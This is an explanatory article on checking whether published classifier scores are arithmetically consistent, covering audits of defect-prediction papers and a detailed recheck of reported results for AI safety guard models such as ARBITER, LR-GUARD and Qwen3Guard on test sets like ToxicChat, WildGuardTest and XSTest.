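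| Outcome | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | A matrix gives the printed values exactly | 100 positives, 900 negatives; recall 0.80, specificity 0.90, accuracy 0.89 |
| Consistent within rounding | A matrix gives the printed values only after rounding | 30 positives, 170 negatives; recall 0.833, specificity 0.900, accuracy 0.890 |
| Inconsistent | No matrix gives the values under the stated model of the experiment | Recall 0.90, specificity 0.92, accuracy 0.95 |
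| Not assessable | The information or the model does not allow a check | Class sizes unknown; recall 0.91, specificity 0.90, accuracy 0.90 |

Readers can learn little about a paper from whether its result falls in the first or second class. In the second example, the classifier caught 25 of 30 positive items. Since 25/30 can't be written exactly as a finite decimal, more careful reporting could not have put the result in the first class.

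In the last example, recall and specificity are so close that an accuracy of 0.90 fits any prevalence from 0 to 1, so the three published scores give a reader almost nothing to test. If the recall were instead 0.95, the specificity 0.80 and the accuracy 0.83, the prevalence would have to lie between 0.133 and 0.267, and a paper that reported 40% positive items would fail the check.

Baygin and colleagues warn that an inconsistent report does not necessarily mean the experiment was faulty. A digit mistyped in the final draft can make the reported scores impossible without affecting the experiment. They add that a missing confusion matrix is not in itself evidence of a wrong result.

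They have not yet tried the four classes on real papers. Their tutorial includes a plan to audit 200 articles from 2022 to 2025, review every inconsistency a second time, and leave articles they could not assess out of the error rate.

### What weakens the check

Errors are harder to catch when a paper rounds its scores to fewer decimals, reports fewer scores or uses a larger test set. In the earlier example of 100 positive and 1,000 negative items, a recall of 0.81 and an F1 of 0.4894 leave only one possible accuracy, 0.8464.

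If the paper rounds F1 to 0.49, FP can be anything from 147 to 153, so seven matrices fit, with accuracies from 0.8436 to 0.8491. If the paper also rounds accuracy to two decimals, either 0.84 or 0.85 would pass the check.

A larger test set has a similar effect. With 10,000 positive and 100,000 negative items and a recall of 0.8100, TP must be 8,100. But an F1 of 0.4894 allows seven values of FP, from 14,999 to 15,005, so the accuracy could be 0.8463 or 0.8464.

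The check tests whether a reported accuracy is possible for the number of test items and whether the reported scores agree with each other. Only the first constraint disappears as the test set grows. On 1,100 items, accuracy can take only 1,101 values, while there are 10,001 four-decimal numbers from 0 to 1, so about eight in nine random misprints would be impossible even without another score to compare them with. On 110,000 items, every four-decimal accuracy is possible. The scores still have to agree with each other, but this exposes only errors larger than the rounding.

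Leaving out a score weakens the check more than either. If the paper on the 1,100 items reports a recall of 0.81 but omits F1, readers can't work out how many negative items were classified correctly, and the accuracy could be anywhere from 0.074 to 0.983.

### How often the check catches a known error

Fazekas and Kovács use the statistical term "power" for the chance that the check catches an error when there is one. They point out that no general figure exists, because the chance depends on the kind of error, the number of decimals and the number of scores. It has to be estimated by simulation, separately for each kind of error.

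They did this for the leak in the studies of preterm birth, where researchers had added synthetic positive records before splitting the data. In each of 1,000 simulated experiments, they drew random numbers of true positives and true negatives for five folds of an enlarged data set with 262 records in each class. They averaged the accuracy, recall and specificity across the folds, rounded the averages, and tested them against the original data set, which has 38 positive records. The check caught 71% of the cases when the scores were rounded to four decimals, and fewer with three or two.

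With a miss rate of 29%, a pass is useful evidence against this one flaw but does not rule it out. If a fifth of the papers in some field had this leak and the check caught 71% of them, about 7% of the papers that passed would still have it.

The 71% may not apply to published classifiers, because it depends on the scores the simulation produced. The leak changes the class mix, which affects accuracy only if recall and specificity differ. A classifier with 0.95 for both has an accuracy of about 0.95 on both the original and the enlarged data, so the check has little discrepancy to detect. Fazekas and Kovács report that the miss rate can fall to 0% in their third application, skin lesions.

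### Errors that no check of this kind can catch

Some errors leave the matrix coherent. If an annotator marks ten clean modules as defective, those modules count as positives, but the totals still add up and the scores are still consistent with one another.

Results inflated by leaked test items usually pass the check too. The preterm leak was detectable because it had changed the number of positive records. If researchers copy test records into the training set and leave the test set alone, the class sizes stay the same and the inflated scores are consistent with them.

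Invented results pass the check if the inventor calculates them from whole-number counts. Someone who makes up 85 true positives, 15 false negatives, 40 false positives and 860 true negatives can publish a recall of 0.850, a precision of 0.680 and an accuracy of 0.945. These metrics agree with each other to the last digit.

The *Introduction* in mlscorecheck's documentation states that the tests cannot guarantee that authors calculated their scores by any standard or presumed protocol. It claims certainty only when a test fails.

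### Slips in the audit papers

The papers that introduced and applied these checks also contain numerical mistakes. These mistakes make good test cases because readers can usually work out from the papers' tables and worked examples what went wrong and whether it matters.

The 2012 paper by Bowes and colleagues has several matrix errors. Its matrix for the study by Seliya, Khoshgoftaar and Zhong amounts to 52 false positives and 32 false negatives on 520 modules, but the published rates require 54 and 30. This mistake can be detected only from the false positive and false negative rates, because the printed matrix has the right total, class sizes and error rate.

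The matrix for a 2007 study by Kutlubay, Turhan and Bener is easier to fault because its four shares add up to 0.9893 instead of 1. The study reported a recall of 0.471, a false positive rate of 0.0834 and an accuracy of 0.8515, which together imply a prevalence of 0.146. The printed shares instead match what the formulas give for a prevalence of 0.122, with TN calculated from the accuracy.

| | Printed in 2012 | Implied by the three scores |
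|---|---|---|
| TP | 0.0575 | 0.0688 |
| FN | 0.0646 | 0.0773 |
| FP | 0.0732 | 0.0712 |
| TN | 0.7940 | 0.7827 |
| Total | 0.9893 | 1.0000 |
| F1 | 0.455 | 0.481 |
| MCC | 0.376 | 0.395 |

Bowes and colleagues may have taken 0.122 from a description of the data set, in which case the row reflects a real inconsistency between the original study's scores and its data. Or they may have made a mistake themselves. Either way, the correction does not change the ranking of the four studies in their table on either F1 or MCC.

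Two of the paper's equations are misprinted. Equation 1 defines the prevalence of faulty modules as (TN + FN) divided by the total, but the numerator should be TP + FN. The worked example below it uses the right counts, (33 + 17) / 150, and gets 0.333, whereas the printed formula would have given 0.767.

Equation 12 misprints the formula for prevalence as d = (e − f + fe)/m, where e is the error rate, f the false positive rate and m the false negative rate. With fd in place of fe, the equation would be true but would have d on both sides. Equation 15 in the same paper has the correct solution, d = (e − f)/(m − f). For the 2004 study by Khoshgoftaar and Seliya, equation 12 gives a prevalence of 0.344 and equation 15 gives 0.023. The matrix in the paper has 0.023, so the misprint did not affect the results.

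The best-known finding in the paper, that Elish and Elish had scored the wrong class, doesn't rely on either equation. The paper's matrix for the kc1 data set has FN and TN swapped, so the recomputed accuracy is 0.8463 instead of the reported 0.8459. Correcting the swap lowers the recall on faulty modules from 0.033 to 0.031 and the F1 from 0.062 to 0.058. This makes the model look slightly worse than Bowes and colleagues said but doesn't change their conclusion.

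Fazekas and Kovács made an error in an example meant to show scores that pass the check. The example has 1,000 positive and 6,000 negative items, an accuracy of 0.6801, an F1 of 0.4004 and a negative predictive value (the share of unflagged items that are truly negative) of 0.9401. They report two solutions, with 743 true positives and either 4,031 or 4,032 true negatives. Those counts give an accuracy of 0.6820 or 0.6821 rather than the stated 0.6801.

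No matrix fits the three scores as printed. An accuracy of 0.6801 and an F1 of 0.4004 together require a TP of 748 and a TN of 4,012, which makes the negative predictive value 0.9409, not the printed value. The test would therefore reject the authors' own example of consistent scores. Changing one digit of the accuracy, from 0.6801 to 0.6821, makes the scores consistent, and the misprint doesn't affect the algorithm. The 2024 journal version repeats the misprint, so the authors and at least one round of reviewers missed it.

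The 2019 audit by Shepperd and colleagues gives two counts of uncheckable results, 715 and 823. Its finding holds with either count, since 15% or 16% of the checkable results were inconsistent.

Another slip in that paper could mislead somewho quotes it. The text gives the number of papers with demonstrable errors as 22 out of 35 (63%), but the correct figure is 22 out of 49, as in the abstract. The table beside the text shows errors in 19 of the 35 papers with checkable matrices (54%). The other three papers with errors are among the 14 whose matrices could not be checked. The text mentions only one such paper among the 14, but the table must be right, because the total of seven significance-test errors only adds up if there are three.

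Shepperd and colleagues also write that the chance of at least one false finding grows linearly with the number of significance tests. The expected number of false findings grows linearly, but the chance of at least one levels off. With 20 independent tests at the usual 0.05 threshold, that chance is 64%, whereas linear growth would make it 100%. The recommendation to correct for multiple tests does not depend on the growth being linear.

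None of these slips overturns a main result, but they show that even authors who think hard about numerical consistency publish inconsistent numbers. A slip is therefore the sensible first guess when a mismatch is small.

### How much difference to allow

An auditor has to decide how far a recomputed score may differ from the printed one before the difference counts as an error. Bowes and colleagues allowed 0.01, and Shepperd and colleagues allowed 0.05. With the wider allowance, an auditor wrongly flags fewer papers but misses more errors.

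Shepperd and colleagues call the narrower range of 0.01 "more conservative", while Fazekas and Kovács call it conservative to widen the range. Which choice is more cautious depends on whether one worries more about missing an error or about reporting one that isn't there.

Five cases show the effect each allowance would have. The last column is for a reader who allows only for rounding and treats averaged scores as if they came from one matrix.

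| Case | Difference | Real contradiction? | Allowing 0.05 | Allowing 0.01 | Allowing for rounding only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of 0.9133 where the counts give 0.9150 | 0.0017 | Yes | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Accuracy of 0.6801 where the counts give 0.6821 | 0.0020 | Yes | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Shares that add up to 0.9893 | 0.0107 | Yes | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Averaged F1 of 0.7443 where averaged precision and recall give 0.7497 | 0.0054 | No | Passed | Passed | False alarm |
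| Averaged F1 of 0.69 where averaged precision and recall give 0.73 | 0.04 | No | Passed | False alarm | False alarm |

No single allowance classifies all five differences correctly, because the two smallest are real errors and the largest is harmless. A single allowance has to cover both rounding and averaging, whose effects can differ in size by a factor of a thousand. It is better to allow for the two separately, as Fazekas and Kovács do.

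That solution is incomplete because the test for averaged scores cannot use F1 or precision. If a paper reports an averaged F1 slightly below the harmonic mean of its averaged precision and recall, a reader has no exact test to run and should classify the result as "not assessable".

A wide allowance is still useful in surveys. Only 3 of the 262 inconsistent results in the 2019 audit failed because a recomputed score differed from the published one by more than 0.05. Those three are unlikely to be rounding errors because the allowance is so wide, though unusual averaging could still explain them. The count is best read as a minimum. Anyone who wants to name a particular paper needs to apply the narrower test and try the other explanations first.

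### Asking the authors first

The strongest reason to write to authors before publishing an accusation is that their answers often change the accusation. Bowes and colleagues report three cases in which authors confirmed the cause of a mismatch by email. One was a misprint, and the other two were unusual definitions that the papers had stated. None of these explanations pointed to a faulty experiment.

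A count of inconsistencies cannot show whether the errors affected an experiment's conclusions. Shepperd and colleagues hoped to find this out by talking to the affected authors, whom they intended to contact about problems that "*seem* to require correction". They added that anyone can make mistakes and that error checking calls for civility.

There are reasonable objections to writing to authors. Letters take time, and an audit of a hundred papers may produce dozens of them. Authors may not answer, and Bowes and colleagues at first got no reply from Elish and Elish. Meanwhile, other researchers go on citing the scores. The figures are also public, so nobody needs permission to do arithmetic on them.

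These are good reasons not to wait indefinitely, but they don't justify skipping the letter. An auditor can send the calculation with the class sizes, definitions and averaging methods it assumes, ask for the four counts, and set a deadline for a reply. If none comes, the auditor can publish the calculation and mention that the letter went unanswered. The wording should claim no more than the arithmetic supports. Any reader can verify the statement "No confusion matrix with 38 positive and 262 negative records gives these scores", but saying "the experiment was faulty" requires evidence from outside the matrix.

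## How can published results for safety classifiers be checked?

Tests of safety classifiers are the AI safety evaluations most like defect prediction. A safety classifier, or guard model, sorts prompts or responses into two classes, harmful and harmless. Developers test these models on public data sets whose class sizes anyone can look up, and many papers report several scores for each result. Well-known guard models include Meta's Llama Guard, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and the Allen Institute for AI's WildGuard.

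Three test sets appear often in published results. ToxicChat contains prompts that real users typed into an online chatbot. WildGuardTest contains prompts written by language models. Some are direct requests, and others are jailbreaks, which disguise a request to get it past a model's safeguards. XSTest contains both harmful prompts and harmless ones that only sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (a running computer program).

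Most of the class sizes below come from *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024). The count for the full ToxicChat test set comes from *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026).

| Test set | Harmful | Harmless | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat, full test set | 362 | 4,721 | 7.1% |
| ToxicChat, only prompts labelled by people | 362 | 2,491 | 12.7% |
| WildGuardTest | 754 | 945 | 44.4% |
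| XSTest | 200 | 250 | 44.4% |
| WildJailbreak | 2,000 | 250 | 88.9% |
| HarmBench prompts | 239 | 0 | 100% |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 0 | 100% |

### Outcomes for four recent papers

*A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) introduced ARBITER, a guard that generates arguments for both a harmless and a harmful reading of a prompt before classifying it. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) describes LR-GUARD, a faster successor that does not write the arguments out. Each guard has three variants, trained on different data. The other two sources are the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) and *CourtGuard* (2026), which includes a result for gpt-oss-safeguard.

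Apart from that one result, the checks cover whole tables or columns, so no result is here because of how it turned out.

| Results | Number | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| ARBITER and LR-GUARD on ToxicChat | 6 | Consistent |
| Seven guards on XSTest | 7 | Consistent |
| ARBITER and LR-GUARD on WildGuardTest | 6 | Inconsistent with the published class sizes |
| Three guards on WildJailbreak | 3 | Inconsistent with the published class sizes |
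| ARBITER and LR-GUARD on AEGIS2.0 | 6 | Not checkable, because neither paper gives class sizes |
| gpt-oss-safeguard in *CourtGuard* | 1 | Not checkable against class sizes, but the scores agree with each other |
| Qwen3Guard and rivals on HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests | 26 | 25 consistent, 1 inconsistent |
| Qwen3Guard and rivals on ToxicChat and WildGuardTest | 26 | Underdetermined, because the report prints only F1 |

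For each of the nine inconsistent results on WildGuardTest and WildJailbreak, the problem is more likely to be the description of the test set than the score.

### Two results by hand

The variant of LR-GUARD trained on ToxicChat has a precision of 82.62%, a recall of 85.36% and a false positive rate of 1.38% on the ToxicChat test set.

- Recall gives 0.8536 × 362 = 309.0, so TP is 309 and FN is 53.
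- Precision gives 309/0.8262 = 374.0 flagged prompts, so FP is 65.
- The false positive rate should then be 65/4,721, or 1.38%, as printed.

Only the last step tests the published figures. It also shows which version of ToxicChat Islam and colleagues used, because 65 false alarms among the 2,491 harmless prompts labelled by people would give a false positive rate of 2.61%. They also report F1 and the false negative rate, but these follow from precision and recall, so they don't provide an independent check.

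The same steps fail on WildGuardTest. The ARBITER variant trained on WildGuardMix, the larger collection that includes this test set, has 91.56% precision, 86.34% recall and a 6.18% false positive rate.

- Recall gives 0.8634 × 754 = 651.0, so TP is 651.
- Precision gives 651/0.9156 = 711.0 flagged prompts, so FP is 60.
- The false positive rate should then be 60/945, or 6.35%, which is not the printed value.

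A false alarm rate of 6.18% with 60 false alarms implies 971 harmless prompts, 26 more than the 945 labelled harmless. Rao and colleagues started with 1,725 prompts, each paired with a response, asked three people to label every pair, and removed items on which no two agreed. The 754 harmful and 945 harmless prompts total 1,699, leaving 26 without a label. A script that treats every prompt not marked "harmful" as harmless would count those 26 as harmless, which could explain the difference. Five of the six results for ARBITER and LR-GUARD fit 754 harmful and 971 harmless prompts to the last digit, and the sixth is one harmful prompt short.

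The 26 prompts could affect rankings. Anywhere from none to all of them could be among ARBITER's 60 false positives, so its false positive rate on the properly labelled prompts is between 3.6% and 6.3%, and its F1 is between 88.9% and 90.5%. Averaged over three training runs, ARBITER's F1 on this test set is 89.10%, and its closest rival's is 89.02%. The 26 prompts could change the score by far more than this 0.08-point gap. The comparison is still fair if every paper treats them the same way, but a reader can't tell from F1 scores alone whether they do.

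WildJailbreak, a set of jailbreak prompts, has a similar problem. ARBITER's false positive rate there is 7.62%, but a rate measured on 250 harmless prompts must be a multiple of 0.4%. ARBITER's rate fits 16 out of 210, LR-GUARD's 9.05% fits 19 out of 210, and the third guard's results also fit 210 but not 250. The test set probably had two versions, because ten of the twelve refusal rates that Rao and colleagues print for it are multiples of 0.4%, as expected with 250 prompts.

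The *mlscorecheck* package so far has ready-made tests only for medical data, and Kovács and Fazekas invite specialists to add tests for their own fields. The class sizes of these safety test sets would be a useful addition, along with a list of each set's versions.

### Filling in blanks

The ARBITER and LR-GUARD papers both use XSTest to measure how often a guard flags harmless prompts, and both call the false positive rate especially relevant there. Both take their results for five older guards from another paper and leave those guards' false positive rates blank. XSTest has 200 harmful and 250 harmless prompts, so a reader can calculate the missing rates from recall and precision. Llama Guard 3 has a recall of 80.0%, so it caught 160 harmful prompts. Its precision of 95.2% means it flagged 168 prompts in total, so eight of the 250 harmless prompts were false alarms, a false positive rate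 of 3.2%.

| Guard | Harmful caught (of 200) | False alarms (of 250) | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 160 | 8 | 3.2% | 87.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 155 | 17 | 6.8% | 83.3% |
| GradSafe | 187 | 24 | 9.6% | 91.0% |
| RLShield (Llama 2) | 193 | 29 | 11.6% | 91.5% |
| RLShield (Llama 3.1) | 182 | 9 | 3.6% | 93.1% |
| ARBITER | 194 | 12 | 4.8% | 95.6% |
| LR-GUARD | 191 | 10 | 4.0% | 95.3% |

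ARBITER and LR-GUARD have the highest F1 scores, although two of the older guards raise fewer false alarms. ARBITER raises four more false alarms than Llama Guard 3 but catches 34 more harmful prompts, and most users would probably accept that trade. Some differences between guards are only a few prompts. Islam and colleagues present LR-GUARD's lower false positive rate as an improvement over ARBITER, but it amounts to two fewer false alarms, and LR-GUARD misses three more harmful prompts.

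The two papers round the older guards' scores to one decimal place and then add a zero, so the second decimal in those rows is unreliable. For example, they list Llama Guard 3's precision as 95.20%, but 160/168 is 95.24%.

### What F1 alone hides

Many papers on safety classifiers report only F1. If P is the number of harmful prompts, F1 is 2TP/(TP + FP + P), where TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives. Even if P is known, one equation can't determine both TP and FP. On a test set the size of XSTest, 169 different confusion matrices give an F1 that rounds to 0.90.

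| TP | FP | Recall | Precision | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 164 | 0 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0% | 0.90 |
| 180 | 20 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 8.0% | 0.90 |
| 200 | 44 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 17.6% | 0.90 |

The false positive rate can range from 0 to about 18%. If a chat service received a million harmless prompts like these, the first guard would block none of them and the third would block 176,000. The first guard would also let through almost a fifth of the harmful prompts, while the third would block them all.

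A reader who knows the class sizes can work out limits on recall and false alarms from any F1. Recall is lowest, at F1/(2 − F1), when there are no false alarms. The number of false alarms is highest, at 2P(1 − F1)/F1, when the guard catches all P harmful prompts.

On ToxicChat, for example, the larger Qwen3Guard model has an F1 of 82.8% in the better of its two modes. That score is consistent with any recall from 71% to 100% and with up to 150 false alarms, which would be 3.2% of the harmless prompts in the full test set or 6.0% of those labelled by people. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* generally follows WildGuard's settings, which suggests that it used only the human-labelled prompts.

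F1 is more informative on a test set with only harmful prompts. There can be no false alarms, so F1 equals 2TP/(TP + P), and TP is the only unknown. Google's ShieldGemma-9B has an F1 of 60.6% on the 239 HarmBench prompts, which means it caught 104 of them, or 43.5%. F1 is still an odd choice for such a test set, because a guard that flagged everything would get 100%.

This method also reveals the one inconsistent result in the Qwen3Guard report. The report lists an F1 of 99.0% for Llama Guard 3 on HarmBench, but catching 234 prompts gives 98.94%, which rounds to 98.9%, and catching 235 gives 99.2%. Rounding 98.94% up would give 99.0%, so the mismatch is weak evidence of even a small error.

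### An area under the curve beside one operating point

Some papers report the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) with the recall and false positive rate at one threshold. Those two rates limit the possible values of the AUROC.

The limits follow from another way to define AUROC, which Baygin and colleagues give as a formula. AUROC is the share of all possible pairs of one harmful and one harmless prompt in which the guard gives the harmful prompt the higher score, with ties counting as half. At a threshold where the guard has recall t and false positive rate f, each pair falls into one of four groups.

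| Harmful prompt | Harmless prompt | Share of pairs | Which has the higher score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | Not flagged | t(1 − f) | The harmful one |
| Not flagged | Flagged | (1 − t)f | The harmless one |
| Flagged | Flagged | tf | Unknown |
| Not flagged | Not flagged | (1 − t)(1 − f) | Unknown |

If the guard orders every unknown pair wrongly, only the pairs in the top row count, and AUROC is t(1 − f). If it orders them all correctly, only the pairs in the second row are lost, and AUROC is 1 − f(1 − t). Therefore

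t(1 − f) ≤ AUROC ≤ 1 − f(1 − t).

With a recall of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.01, the AUROC must lie between 0.80 × 0.99 = 0.792 and 1 − 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.998. Nearly any AUROC a developer would want to publish falls in this range. The range is wide because the guard flags neither prompt in 19.8% of pairs, and results at a single threshold don't show which of those two prompts scored higher.

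Class sizes don't appear in the formula, so the check can't detect a wrong description of the test set. It also can't detect swapped classes, because treating harmless prompts as the positive class gives the same two limits.

An AUROC value that passes this check can still be suspicious. If the ROC curve is concave, meaning it has no dents, AUROC is at least (1 + t − f)/2, which is 0.895 in this example. Real curves can have dents, so a printed value of 0.85 would be odd but wouldn't prove an error. A second operating point helps more because it tightens the limits. If the same guard also has a recall of 0.90 at a false positive rate of 0.05, they become 0.887 and 0.994.

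*CourtGuard* reports a recall of 0.901, a specificity of 0.931 and an AUROC of 0.916 for gpt-oss-safeguard. With that recall and specificity, the AUROC must be between 0.839 and 0.993. The reported value passes this check, but a misprint such as 0.961 would also pass.

The printed AUROC is also exactly halfway between the limits, which is the mean of recall and specificity. The same is true, to within rounding, in all 23 rows of that table. This happens when someone computes AUROC from yes/no labels instead of scores, because every unknown pair is then a tie. Such an AUROC always passes the check and adds no information to recall and specificity. It also shouldn't be ranked against AUROCs computed from scores.

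*Poly-Guard* (2025), a benchmark that includes commercial guards, reports recall, false positive rate and F1 because many of those guards return only a verdict, without the scores needed to draw a curve. These metrics are also more useful to readers than a curve, since anyone who knows the class sizes can recompute the confusion matrix from recall and false positive rate, then check the reported F1 against it.

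### Which class is positive?

Most papers on safety classifiers treat harmful items as the positive class, but not all state this. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026) makes it clear in a few lines by naming unsafe as the positive class and printing the formula for each score.

The choice of positive class matters most on imbalanced test sets. LR-GUARD's F1 on ToxicChat is 84.0%, but it would be 98.7% with harmless prompts as the positive class. On XSTest, the same swap would raise ARBITER's F1 only from 95.6% to 96.4%. The swap would also be easy to miss there, because the implied prevalence would move only from 44% to 56%.

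Even the description of a test set can have its classes reversed. Rao and colleagues made a set of 446 model responses to XSTest prompts. The paper's text lists 368 of the responses as harmful and 78 as benign, but one of its tables reverses the two numbers. The published F1 scores show that the table is almost certainly right. If 368 responses were harmful, a guard that flagged all 446 would have an F1 of 90.4%, and eight of the twelve guards in the paper scored lower. If 78 were harmful, flagging everything would give 29.8%, and all twelve scored higher.

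These responses also form a different test set from the XSTest prompts, although the Qwen3Guard report labels its column of response results "XSTest". A reader who used the prompt counts, 200 and 250, to check that column would be using the wrong data.

### Filtered and relabelled test sets

ToxicChat has at least two versions, both listed in the table of class sizes, and some teams make their own. *Granite Guardian* (2024), on IBM's guard models, keeps only the prompts labelled by people and counts a prompt as harmful if it is toxic or a jailbreak attempt. This changes which prompts are positive, so the figure of 362 no longer applies. *CourtGuard* uses samples of 270 items from ToxicChat and 180 from XSTest. Scores from any of these versions can be correct, but they are not comparable with scores on the full datasets.

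The published class sizes are sometimes doubtful. A second table in *WildGuard* gives WildGuardTest 810 harmful and 946 harmless prompts, a total of 1,756, which is more than the 1,725 that Rao and colleagues started with. ARBITER's recall of 86.34% is also impossible on 810 prompts, since 699 correct gives 86.30% and 700 gives 86.42%. *aiXamine* (2025), a system for testing language models, lists 574 harmful prompts in WildGuardTest, which looks like 754 with two digits swapped. If a check fails, it is therefore worth trying every published version of the class sizes before suspecting the scores.

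### Averages over categories, languages and training runs

Averages of per-category scores often leave out false alarms. ARBITER's F1 scores for the 14 categories of harm in WildGuardTest have a mean of 93.4%, while its overall F1 in the same run is 88.9%. Each category contains only harmful prompts, so the 60 false alarms lower only the overall F1.

These category scores provide an extra check because each one gives an exact count. For example, there are 48 prompts about cyberattacks, and an F1 of 98.95% means ARBITER caught 47 of them. Its counts for all 14 categories add up to 651, which matches the count from its overall recall. LR-GUARD's counts add up to 653, which also matches its overall recall.

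The main problem with results across languages is that a mean gives little information about any one language. The Qwen3Guard report gives WildGuard's F1 on RTP-LX, a set of toxic prompts in many languages, as 93.9% in English, 17.3% in Arabic and 43.9% on average. That average covers 40 languages, but *Exstill* (2026), which also tests guards on RTP-LX, describes the set as covering 28.

*Exstill* also uses a translation of WildGuardTest into 17 languages. A reader could check scores pooled over all the languages by multiplying both class sizes by 17, but could not check an F1 averaged across them.

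The main results for ARBITER and LR-GUARD are F1 scores averaged over three training runs, so a reader can't rebuild a confusion matrix from them. But both papers also report standard deviations, and with three runs, no single score can be more than 1.155 standard deviations from the mean. LR-GUARD's nine detailed results come from one of its three runs, and their F1 scores are all within this limit, two of them barely.

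### Settings chosen separately for each test set

Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", for prompts that some policies would allow and others would not. Strict mode counts these prompts as harmful, and loose mode counts them as harmless. The larger model's average F1 on seven sets of English prompts is 90.0%, but that average uses whichever mode scored higher on each set.

| Guard and mode | Average F1 on seven sets |
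|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B, better mode for each set | 90.0% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, always loose | 86.3% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, always strict | 86.2% |
| PolyGuard-Qwen-7B, which has one mode | 87.0% |

With either mode fixed, Qwen3Guard falls slightly behind PolyGuard. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* discloses that it chose a mode for each test set, and it reports results for both modes. It makes the reasonable argument that the test sets define harm differently and that users who know their own policy can pick the mode that suits it. But those users have to pick before seeing how the guard performs, while the report chose after seeing results on the labeled test sets, an advantage PolyGuard did not get. *Exstill* follows the same practice.

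Tuning the threshold separately for each test set causes the same problem and is harder to spot, because a paper may print only the tuned results. Each result can pass a consistency check because it comes from a real confusion matrix. The check only helps when a single row mixes settings, such as recall from strict mode and precision from loose mode.

### Answers that nobody could read

Many guards are language models that write out their verdict, and sometimes their output contains no readable verdict. *CourtGuard* mentions such errors among smaller models. Suppose a guard catches 72 of 100 harmful prompts, misses 8 and gives unreadable answers to the other 20. Its recall is 72% if the testers count unreadable answers as "harmless", 92% if they count them as "harmful" and 90% if they drop them.

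Counting these answers as safe or as harmful doesn't change the class sizes, so the check can't detect it, though *Adversarial Distilled Retrieval-Augmented Guarding Model for Online Malicious Intent Detection* (2025) states its rule: a prompt counts as safe unless WildGuard's output is "harmful request: yes". Dropping the answers makes the test set smaller, which can show up in the scores.

The evaluation of LR-GUARD on WildGuardTest may have left out one harmful prompt. The variant trained on AEGIS2.0, a safety data set from Nvidia, has a reported recall of 87.92%. No number of correct classifications out of 754 harmful prompts gives that figure, since 662 gives 87.80% and 663 gives 87.93%. But 662 out of 753 gives 87.92%, and the reported precision and false positive rate are also consistent with 753 prompts.

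The results on AEGIS2.0 support the same conclusion. They can't be checked in the usual way because the class sizes aren't published, but ARBITER's three results all fit a test set of 1,059 harmful and 905 harmless prompts to the last digit. LR-GUARD's three results don't fit those numbers, but they do fit if one, two or four prompts are missing, depending on the variant.

Unreadable answers could explain this, but a shorter data file can't, because the number missing differs between variants tested on the same data. Islam and colleagues force ARBITER to answer in a valid format, and they describe no such restriction for LR-GUARD. They don't mention dropping any answers either, so this explanation is only a guess, and it would change LR-GUARD's recall on AEGIS2.0 by about 0.2 percentage points at most. Reporting the number of unreadable answers and how the testers counted them would settle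 the question.

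## What can be checked when a report gives only a rate?

Many AI safety results are not based on a confusion matrix. An attack success rate is the share of attempts to elicit harmful output that succeed. Every test item is an attack, so there is no negative class. Exam accuracy also has no confusion matrix, because answers are only marked right or wrong and the model has nothing to flag. The methods used to check safety classifier results don't work for either measure.

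A reader can check whether a single rate is possible for the number of items tested. They can check more if the report also gives a confidence interval, a second score, or the error rates of the judge that graded the responses.

### Percentages that no count can give

If a model answers n questions once each, its accuracy is a multiple of 1/n. If it answers them k times and the accuracy is averaged over the runs, the result is a multiple of 1/(nk). *The GRIM Test*, by Brown and Heathers, applied the same reasoning to means of whole-number ratings and found impossible means in about half of the psychology articles it could check. In its opening example, 28 people rate a statement from 1 to 7, and the reported mean is 5.19. A total of 145 gives 5.18 and 146 gives 5.21, so no set of ratings gives 5.19.

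A reader can check a percentage by multiplying it by the number of graded answers and seeing whether the whole number just below or above the result gives the reported percentage. On 100 prompts run once, a rate of 92.5% would need 92 and a half successes. GPQA Diamond, a common test of graduate-level science, has 198 questions. In a single run, 167 correct answers give 84.3% and 168 give 84.8%, so an accuracy of 84.5% is impossible.

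A percentage reported to one decimal place can take 1,001 values, from 0.0 to 100.0, and the check rules out fewer of them as the number of graded answers approaches 1,001.

| Graded answers (nk) | Possible percentages, out of 1,001 | Share of random misprints caught |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 101 | 90% |
| 198 | 199 | 80% |
| 500 | 501 | 50% |
| 990 | 991 | 1% |
| 1,000 or more | 1,001 | 0% |

The fourth row is the 198-question test run five times, for 990 answers in total. An accuracy of 84.5% is possible there, because 837 correct answers out of 990 is 84.545%, which rounds to 84.5%. Whole percentages can't be checked this way once there are 100 answers, because every whole percentage is then possible. The same happens to percentages with two decimals at 10,000 answers. A table with several rates gives a reader more chances to find an error. If each of six misprinted values independently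 has a 75% chance of looking possible, all six will look possible only 18% of the time.

A rate's denominator doesn't always count every run. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) distinguish a one-shot rate, which counts every attempt, from a rate that counts a prompt as broken if any of several attempts succeeds. They liken comparing the two to comparing two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another. The two rates can also take different values. With 100 prompts and two attempts each, the average over attempts can be 92.5% (185 out of 200), but the share of prompts broken must be a whole percentage.

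A wrong denominator has led to a false alarm in psychology. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) recounts a dispute over experiments by Wisman and Shrira on whether men can smell women's sexual arousal. Sakaluk assumed one rating per participant and judged several of the reported means impossible. Wisman and Shrira replied that each participant's score combined two or three ratings. With a denominator two or three times as large, some of these means became possible.

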